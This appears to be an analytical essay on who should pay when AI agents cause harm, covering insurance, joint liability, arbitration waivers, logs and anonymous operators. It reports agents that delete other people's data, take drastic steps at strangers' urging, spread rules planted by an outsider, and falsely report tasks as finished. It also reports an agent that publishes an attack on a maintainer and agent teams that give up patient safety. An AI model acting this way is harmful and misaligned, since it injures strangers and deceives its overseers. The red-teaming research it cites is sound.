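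In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) expects disputes over the new exclusions. If the firm's careless permissions and the agent's bad choice both contributed to the deletion, the firm could argue that the loss arose from an ordinary administrative mistake, while the insurer would blame the AI.

Insurers have reasons to be cautious. Joe Lam of Verisk, ISO's parent company, told Insurance Journal that without exclusions, some insurers might refuse to cover a customer at all. Li, an actuary, writes in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that the risk from agents is hard to price because they leave thin records and don't behave the same way twice. An insurer can't easily set a premium if it doesn't know whether the chance of a deletion is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000.

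Independent Agent reports that other insurers, including Munich Re and Armilla, have introduced cover for generative AI. It also describes a policy from a start-up, Testudo, that covers third parties' financial losses from errors in AI output. The accounting firm could be a typical customer, though it would need to confirm that "output" includes deleting a file. Testudo planned to start without insuring AI developers or companies that customise models, because other policies already covered businesses that sell AI as a service. The builder would therefore have to rely on the kind of policy from which insurers have begun to exclude AI.

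### Should insurance be compulsory?

People with few assets have little financial reason to insure voluntarily. Full cover for the user with $20,000 would cost at least $200 a year, and nine-tenths of that would pay for losses the user would never have to bear.

Compulsory insurance could solve this. If premiums equalled the expected loss, a user would pay $200 without the safeguard and $40 with it. The user would then buy the $25 safeguard to save $160 in premiums, and victims could collect the full $200,000.

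Compulsory insurance works only if the insurer can see who takes precautions. Shavell warns that otherwise it could make people less careful, because they no longer risk even their own assets. He expects insurers to find it easier to verify a safety device than someone's behaviour. An insurer could check that an agent moves files to a recoverable folder or that a firm has restricted the agent's access, which are also the precautions that work best. It couldn't check whether a user reads each list of files before clicking "approve".

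A San Francisco start-up called Harbor plans to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Such monitoring could give insurers the records they need to set prices, though an accounting firm's clients might not want another company watching what happens to their tax files.

Shavell (2005) points out in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that requiring insurance can also keep out people with little money. Requiring them to own enough to cover the largest possible loss would be harsher. In an example from Shavell's 1986 paper, a chemical plant has expected losses of about $100,000 but could cause several million dollars of damage. Requiring its owner to have $2 million would exclude people who could easily afford the expected losses.

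Most American states require car owners to carry insurance because cars are useful but endanger strangers. A similar argument supports requiring insurance from companies that sell or deploy agents able to delete or change other people's property. The argument is much weaker for someone who uses an agent to book a flight, and a single policy for the developer would be cheaper to run than 10,000 policies for its users. Legislators would also have to stop insurers from excluding the losses the law required them to cover. Even then, under a negligence rule, strangers would bear the losses that careful companies cause unless a public fund paid for them.

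### Would developer liability hold back useful products?

The filing agent's $65 price rise would add 27% to a $240 subscription, so some customers would cancel, but that can be the better outcome. If someone values the agent at only $10 a year more than it costs to provide, and their use of it imposes $40 of expected loss on strangers even with the safeguard, society is better off when that person files by hand.

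Herbosch objects more convincingly that an AI product can also help people who don't pay for it. Self-driving cars might reduce accidents for everyone on the road, and AI used in drug research could benefit future patients. A developer that pays for all the harm it causes but can't charge for all the benefits may build too little. Herbosch therefore considers reducing developers' liability, but concedes that this would shift some of the harm back to victims. He suggests society could share the cost through mandatory insurance or public subsidies.

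A subsidy is fairer than lower liability because the people who benefit pay for it, rather than victims who may not have benefited at all. The argument barely applies to the filing agent anyway, because nearly all of the agent's benefits go to customers who already pay for them.

Legal costs are a more practical concern. If the builder spent as much on lawyers as on compensation, the remaining $40 per user would become $80 and the total would be $105, still well below the $200 that deletions cost without the safeguard. Punitive damages, which made up most of the award against Tesla in the Autopilot case, are harder to build into a price, and a small builder couldn't survive a judgment of that size. A large developer could pay from its own funds. But if insurers keep withdrawing cover, small builders might have to leave the market even when their agents are safer.

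## Which divisions of responsibility leave the victim with no one to hold to account?

When a small developer closes because it can't get insurance, the agents it sold may keep running on its customers' computers. Anyone those agents harm after that has no developer to sue, however strict the law on developers is. Every division of responsibility handles some harms badly, and for a few harms, none of them works.

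### Five divisions, five harms

Under three of the divisions, one party (the user, the deployer or the developer) pays for all the harm the agent causes, without proof of fault. Under a fault rule, each party pays only for harm caused by its own carelessness, which is roughly how negligence works now. Under joint liability, the victim can claim the whole loss from the developer or the deployer without proving fault, and whichever one pays can recover a share from the others, including a careless user.

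Suppose a court treats the $200,000 of deleted records as property, so that the ordinary rules on damage apply. Suppose also that a shop's AI agent overcharges 50,000 customers by $12 each, and that a delivery firm's agent wrongly marks a restaurant as closed on an online map, costing it $4,000 in bookings. The table also includes a harm that agents from several companies cause together, and a harm caused by an agent whose operator (the person running it) can't be found. Suppose throughout that the developer can pay and that today's contract terms and rules on financial loss stay as they are.

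| Harm | User pays | Deployer pays | Developer pays | Each pays for its own fault | Joint liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 of a stranger's records | $20,000, all the user has | $30,000, all the firm has | $200,000 | Nothing if everyone was careful | $200,000 |
| $12 each from 50,000 customers | Customers bear it themselves | Owed, but not worth claiming alone | Owed, but not worth claiming alone | The same, with fault to prove | Owed, but not worth claiming alone |
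| A restaurant's lost bookings | Probably nothing | Probably nothing | Probably nothing | Probably nothing | Probably nothing |
| Harm from several companies' agents | Unclear which user | Unclear which deployer | Unclear which developer | Nothing without proof of who was careless | Full, if the victim can link one company to the harm |
| Operator can't be found | Nothing | Nothing | Full, unless the software is free | Only if the developer was careless | Full, unless the software is free |

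Making the user pay fails in every row. Joint liability does best, but it doesn't help the restaurant and barely helps the overcharged customers, because their problems have little to do with who is liable.

### No fault, or no money

A victim can go unpaid because nobody was careless or because the liable party has too little money. Nuclear law addresses both problems. Under international conventions dating from the 1960s, victims of a nuclear accident can claim only from the plant's operator, an arrangement lawyers call channelling. The operator is liable without proof of fault, must carry insurance or other financial security, and usually owes no more than a fixed maximum. Victims don't have to work out whether a faulty valve, a bad design or an engineer's mistake caused the accident, and suppliers don't each have to insure against the same disaster. The European Union's product liability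 directive excludes accidents covered by these conventions.

For AI agents, the natural choice would be the company that sells the agent under its own name. The company that lost its records would only have to identify the product, and the builder could argue with the model developer and the accounting firm about the cause.

The main objection to channelling is that it gives everyone else less reason to prevent harm. The accounting firm could have withdrawn its agent's access to the shared folder for $5 per client, but it has no financial reason to do so if the builder always pays. It would have a reason if the builder had a right to recover the money from careless firms. The nuclear conventions mostly deny operators that right, unless a contract grants it or someone caused the accident deliberately, so a law on agents shouldn't copy them too closely.

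The party that the law holds liable can also run out of money. Japanese law made TEPCO, the operator of the Fukushima plant, solely liable for the 2011 accident and shielded General Electric, which had supplied some of the reactors. The claims far exceeded what TEPCO could pay, and the government had to finance them.

Joint liability makes this outcome less likely, because a victim who cannot recover from one company can claim against another. It costs more, since several companies have to insure against the same loss. The EU directive, which uses joint liability, reduces this burden for small suppliers. A company that builds a small firm's software into its product can agree in advance not to recover from that firm if the software is defective. The agreement changes how the two companies share the bill but does not reduce the victim's compensation.

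### Twelve dollars each

The overcharged customers have a claim under most of the divisions, but few people will spend an afternoon on paperwork to get $12 back. If one in 1,000 did, the shop would refund 50 people a total of $600 and keep the other $599,400. A class action would put the whole $600,000 at stake.

Many online terms, including X's, rule out class actions with a waiver, often alongside an arbitration clause that sends each dispute to a private decision-maker instead of a court. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) examined the terms of 86 AI tools and found arbitration clauses in 51% and class waivers in 47%. An earlier study of other online businesses found 66% and 65%. AI companies are therefore not unusually harsh here, although counting tools doesn't show how many customers the waivers cover. A substantial majority of the 86 also ruled out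 negligence claims and required customers to bring disputes in the company's home jurisdiction, which makes a $12 claim even less attractive.

The best evidence on what waivers do comes from American consumer finance. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that consumers in the markets it studied filed roughly 600 arbitration cases and 1,200 individual federal lawsuits a year. Arbitration clauses affected as many as 80 million people in the credit card market alone. Only about 25 arbitrations a year concerned consumers' claims of $1,000 or less, according to a bureau fact sheet.

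Class actions reached far more people. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Consumer Bureau Moves to Restrict Mandatory Arbitration Clauses* (2015) reports that over five years they made about 32 million consumers a year eligible for relief. The settlements totaled $2.7 billion, and about 18% of that went to lawyers. That is roughly $17 per eligible consumer before the lawyers' share, and not everyone who is eligible collects. But hardly anyone would have pursued such small sums alone, and the companies had to pay them.

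Banking groups drew the opposite conclusion from the same research. Inside Mortgage Finance's *CFPB's Own Study Shows Benefits Of Arbitration, Industry Groups Say* (2015) describes a letter in which three of them pointed out that customers who won in arbitration recovered about 166 times as much, on average, as the typical class member. That is a good reason to keep arbitration available for someone with a $5,000 dispute, but it does little to justify banning class actions, because the average counts only winners. Consumers won relief on their own claims in just 32 of the 341 cases that arbitrators decided.

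Collective claims have also worked against automated systems. Australia's Robodebt scheme used a crude calculation to demand money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. Blycha and colleagues cite it as an example of large-scale harm from automated decisions. Few recipients could have fought the government alone, but a class action led to a settlement in 2020.

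The obvious remedy is a right to sue together that no contract can remove. The FAIR Act, a bill that Gilles (2024) supported in testimony to the US Senate, would ban compulsory arbitration in consumer, employment, antitrust and civil rights disputes. Newman and Sawicki would also void certain one-sided terms, but they warn that a void clause can still deter customers who believe it. They therefore suggest penalties for companies that use many such terms.

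Class actions often enrich lawyers and pay customers very little, which is the usual objection to them. But after lawyers' fees at the CFPB's 18%, a class action would leave each of the 50,000 overcharged customers with $9.84, and the shop would no longer have a reason to let the error continue.

Lawyers have also found a way around the waivers. Goodwin's *Forces of Law 2026* (2025) describes law firms filing thousands of nearly identical arbitration claims at once. Companies that promised to pay the fees then face an enormous bill, and according to Gilles, some have gone to court to escape the arbitration their own contracts require. This gives customers some bargaining power, but only if a law firm can find and sign up thousands of them, which is hard when each has lost $12 and may not have noticed.

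### Losses that the law leaves out

In many countries, the restaurant has no claim against a stranger whose carelessness caused its loss, because nobody was hurt and nothing was broken. In 1931 the American judge Benjamin Cardozo warned against liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". If a driver's moment of inattention blocks a bridge, hundreds of shops may lose some trade, and having to compensate them all could ruin the driver.

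That reasoning is weaker for many of the things agents do. The delivery firm's agent changed one restaurant's listing, and that restaurant bore the loss. Legislators could allow claims for financial loss when an agent acts directly on an identifiable person's account, listing or booking, while still excluding knock-on losses. People would argue over which losses qualify, but the EU directive goes too far by excluding all purely financial loss.

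People who use an agent themselves may also have a claim under a contract, which can cover financial loss. Loyal Agents proposes that companies accept duties of loyalty and care, which would help these users. If the company behind Sebastian Heyneman's agent had promised to ask before making any large commitment, he could have claimed the cost of his Davos sponsorship from the company for breaking that promise.

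But a company that accepts these duties voluntarily will lose business to cheaper rivals unless customers notice the difference. The duties also protect only the user, and loyalty to the user can harm other people. The agent that cancelled a stranger's place in a gym class was moving its own user up the waiting list. A duty of loyalty would need an exception for harm to strangers, and those strangers would need a claim of their own.

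### Several agents, several owners

Suppose the accounting firm's agent had asked a storage company's agent whether the folder was still in use, and the storage agent had answered no, relying on an incorrect summary written by a third company's agent. The owner of the records would have to reconstruct an exchange among three companies' agents, and each company would have a reason to blame the other two. A single company's product can be nearly as confusing when, as *Operational Agency* notes, one instruction starts a team of subagents.

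For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues invited 20 AI researchers to try to break a group of agents over two weeks. The agents ran on OpenClaw, the free program from the gym case. They had their own email accounts, a long-term memory and few restrictions on what they could do on their virtual computers. Some had different owners, and they could write to each other and to people.

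In one of the study's eleven cases, a researcher who didn't own the agent asked it to keep a secret, and later to delete the email containing the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails. After she twice approved a more drastic option, it wiped its own email setup, which the owner then had to reinstall. The secret was still in the mailbox at the email provider.

Shapira and colleagues ask whether the fault lay with the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who hadn't restricted access, the makers of the agent software, or the company that trained the model. They conclude that responsibility under current designs is "neither clearly attributable nor enforceable". That seems too strong for this case, since a court could start with the researcher, who kept pressing for the deletion, and the owner, who had left the agent open to strangers.

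The conclusion fits better when one agent influences another. In one case, an outsider persuaded an agent to adopt rules in an online document that the outsider could still edit. The agent later sent the link to a second agent without being told to. If the second agent had followed those rules and harmed someone, the victim might have traced the harm to the second agent's owner, who had never dealt with the outsider and knew nothing about the document.

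Contact between agents sometimes helped. One agent warned another that the same person had made a suspicious request to both of them, and the two agreed on a more cautious policy. The study can't show how common either outcome is, because the participants were trying to cause failures, the software was at an early stage, and the researchers didn't set out to measure failure rates.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026). They gave the same job to a single agent and to a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all using the same Claude model. They repeated this about 30 times for each arrangement with each of five models.

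In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The goals were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both. The test set had 100 patients, 28 with sepsis, so a program had to treat at least 27 patients at $4,000 each to meet the first goal. Discharging the other 73 at $500 each would still bring the average to $1,445. The agents had to decide how much safety to give up to save money.

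The teams sacrificed more sepsis detection than the single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was about 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the remaining two.

To find out why, the researchers used a language model to analyse the transcripts. They found that teams tested the finished program less often, discovered less often that it missed patients, and were less likely to attempt a fix when they did. These three behaviours accounted for 84% of the average gap. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from psychology for what happens when each bystander leaves an emergency to the others. Developers usually want an agent to stick to its assigned part, but in these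 teams no agent's part included responsibility for the patients.

The explanation had less support in a second job, a program that recommends news articles. Teams again did worse on safety, by 3 points with Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 points with the other models, but the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The experiments also used no models from other companies.

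Adding reviewers or a group chat didn't reliably help. The most reliable fix was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change any file, and to have the project manager write down the safety requirements first. So a company that runs a team of agents should find it hard to prove reasonable care just by showing how many agents checked the work.

If one company runs all of the nine agents, the victim hardly needs to know which one failed, because any rule that makes the company answer for its agents covers them all. Tracing the failure becomes a legal problem when the agents belong to different companies. Joint liability helps because the victim has to link only one of those companies to the harm, but the victim still needs evidence of that link.

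### What logs can prove

Yao proposes treating the record of exchanges between user and agent as the main evidence in such cases. A court would look for where the agent went beyond the job it had permission to do. In Heyneman's case, the log should show that the agent had permission to look for meetings and never asked him about a sponsorship. With several agents, each company's log would record what its agent received and sent, so a court could find where the false statement about the folder began.

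Logs can be unreliable evidence. In *Agents of Chaos*, agents several times reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished. They could also edit their own memory and instructions, and an impostor got one to delete its files, including its records of dealing with people. A useful log therefore has to be kept outside the agent's control and record what the agent's tools actually did.

Companies may also delete logs before anyone asks for them. The EU's AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months. Under the product liability directive, a victim has three years to bring a claim, counting from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. Someone who discovers after a year that photographs are missing could still sue, but the logs might already be gone. Courts could reduce the problem by presuming against a company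 that fails to keep its logs, as the directive already does when a company refuses to disclose evidence it has.

The main objection to keeping complete logs is privacy. A complete log of a filing agent's work would contain the tax affairs of every client, and keeping it for three years would make it a target for hackers. Companies could keep full records only of risky actions, such as deletions and payments, and shorter records of everything else.

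### Operators who can't be found

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used software library. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, rejected it, and the agent published a 1,100-word article attacking him. The agent's operator later came forward but remained anonymous, as Shambaugh describes in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

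The operator set up the agent on OpenClaw to find and fix bugs in scientific software. When the agent reported comments from other people, the operator usually replied something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator claimed not to have ordered the article or read it before publication, but left the agent running for six days afterwards. The agent had used models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it was doing.

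Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the article on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed it to, and a 5% chance that a human pretending to be an agent wrote it. In each case a person ought to answer for the article, because they supervised the agent badly, ordered the attack or wrote it themselves. Making the user responsible is the right rule here, but it doesn't help Shambaugh, because he doesn't know whom to name in a claim. Making the model developer responsible isn't much easier, since he would have to find out whose model wrote the article.

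American courts let people sue an unknown defendant and can order websites to hand over identifying details. But this takes time and money, and may lead only to a disposable email address.

One proposed remedy is to give each agent an identifier that can be traced to a person or company, like a car's number plate. Shapira and colleagues review several versions of this idea and report that NIST, the US standards agency, made agent identity a priority of an initiative it announced in February 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also lists identity systems among the requirements for agent safety, and notes that agents generally lack transparency and standard safety practices.

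An agent's identifier, like a car's number plate, needn't reveal the owner's name to everyone who sees it. A registry could release the name only when a court ordered it. People with good reasons for anonymity, such as a dissident who publishes through an agent, would still have to trust the registry. Criminals would use stolen identities or none. Identifiers would therefore work best on careless operators, such as the operator of the agent MJ Rathbun, who may have had no plan to hide until something went wrong.

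Another rule in the EU directive is worth borrowing. A victim who can't identify a manufacturer or another liable company in the EU can ask the shop that sold the product to name one, or to name its own supplier. A shop that fails to do so within a month becomes liable itself, and the same can apply to some online marketplaces. A similar rule could require a website that lets agents publish or trade to name a harmful agent's operator or accept liability for the harm. Websites might then protect themselves by banning agents or by demanding identity documents from every user, including those who have never run an agent.

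*The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that agents carry insurance or lock up cryptocurrency as a deposit against the damage they might do, so that victims can be paid even if nobody responsible is found. Insurance looks more promising, because most people couldn't afford to use an agent that needed a deposit large enough to cover serious harm. Either approach works only if websites refuse to deal with agents that have no insurance or deposit.

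### Free software and compensation funds

A victim may know exactly which software caused the harm and still find that no company sold it. The EU directive exempts non-commercial free software to avoid hampering innovation and research, according to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*. The exemption is sensible because a volunteer who gives away code earns nothing from it to cover accidents, and would probably stop publishing if one user's mistake could cost them $200,000.

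The exemption has limits. IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024) notes that supplying software in exchange for personal data sometimes counts as commercial, so a free agent that collects its users' data may not qualify. A company that builds free software into a product it sells is also liable for defects in the free part. But when someone downloads the software and runs it at home, there may be no commercial supplier to claim from unless a defect in a commercial model caused the harm. That leaves the user, who may have no money or be impossible to find.

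Compensation funds can pay victims who have no one to hold liable. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau has compensated victims of uninsured drivers since 1946, and it also covers hit-and-run accidents. Motor insurers finance it, so in effect insured drivers pay for it. The EU's product liability directive allows member states to use or create similar schemes, preferably without public money, for people harmed by defective products when nobody is liable under its rules, or when the liable companies are insolvent or no longer exist.

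A levy on companies that sell agents could finance a fund for victims who have nobody else to collect from. With the builder's safeguard in place, the filing agent causes an expected loss of $40 per user each year. The fund would need about $4 per user each year if one victim in ten had nobody else to collect from, or $20 if half did, plus its running costs.

The main objection is that careful people would pay for careless ones. People who run free agents at home might contribute nothing and cause a large share of the claims. The fund could try to recover money from any operator it could identify, but it would often fail, since these are mostly people whom victims couldn't find or collect from. It would also have to check, again using logs, that the damage was caused by an agent and not by a hacker or a forgetful employee.

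A fund also gives victims nobody to question, so it would have done little for Shambaugh, who wanted to know who was behind the article and why.

### The three questions again

A division of responsibility can fail in practice because it assigns a risk to the wrong party. The questions about control, harm to others and ability to pay help identify such divisions.

| Division | Can the party control the risk? | Who suffers if it fails? | Can it bear the cost? |
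|---|---|---|---|
| User pays | Usually only when setting the agent up | The user and strangers | Rarely |
| Deployer pays | Access and set-up, but not the model | Customers and strangers | Large organisations can |
| Developer pays | The model and its safeguards, but not each customer's set-up | Customers and strangers | Large companies can |
| Each pays for its own fault | Yes, each pays only for its own carelessness | Strangers bear whatever is nobody's fault | Only if the careless party has money |
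| Joint liability | Usually somebody in the chain can | Strangers are safer, because another party can pay | Yes, if either the developer or the deployer can |

Making the user pay does badly on all three questions whenever an agent can harm strangers. For example, Newman and Sawicki found that virtually all the terms they studied could make users compensate the company if they broke a promise not to infringe copyright, even unknowingly. Someone who asks for a birthday poster has no practical way to check it against every existing picture. Newman and Sawicki call such users "copyright crumple zones", after Elish's term for people who absorb the blame for a machine.

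The fault rule best matches liability to control, since developers, deployers and users don't pay for what they handled properly. If none of them is found at fault, however, the victim bears the loss despite having had no control over the agent. Joint liability protects the victim, but it can make a careful developer pay first for a deployer's mistake. That seems unfair until the developer recovers the money from the deployer, and remains unfair if the deployer has none. Either rule can leave a blameless party with the loss, but the developer, unlike the victim, chose to sell agents and can spread the cost over its customers.

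### When the user should answer

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, two lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. According to Yao, they kept defending the citations after others questioned whether the cases existed, and the court found that they had abandoned their role as gatekeepers. It fined them and their firm $5,000. There were three reasons to hold the users responsible. A lawyer can look up a case in minutes, the false citations wasted the time of the court and the other side, and a law firm can afford $5,000. If OpenAI had paid instead, lawyers would have had less reason to check the citations in later briefs.

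Holding users responsible also works when they tell an agent to do harm or ignore a clear and specific warning. It works for modest losses that fall on the user and that a simple precaution would have prevented, such as an unwanted purchase within a spending limit the user chose. In these cases the user knows more than anyone else about what is going wrong, or can stop it with almost no effort.

A user's knowledge can change during an incident. The operator of MJ Rathbun, a bug-fixing agent, may not have foreseen that it would attack anybody. But once the article was online and complaints had arrived, the operator could have switched the agent off without any expertise, and leaving it running put other people at risk. From that point the operator had as much control as any developer and should answer for whatever the agent did next. It is not known who the operator is or whether they could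 pay for the harm.
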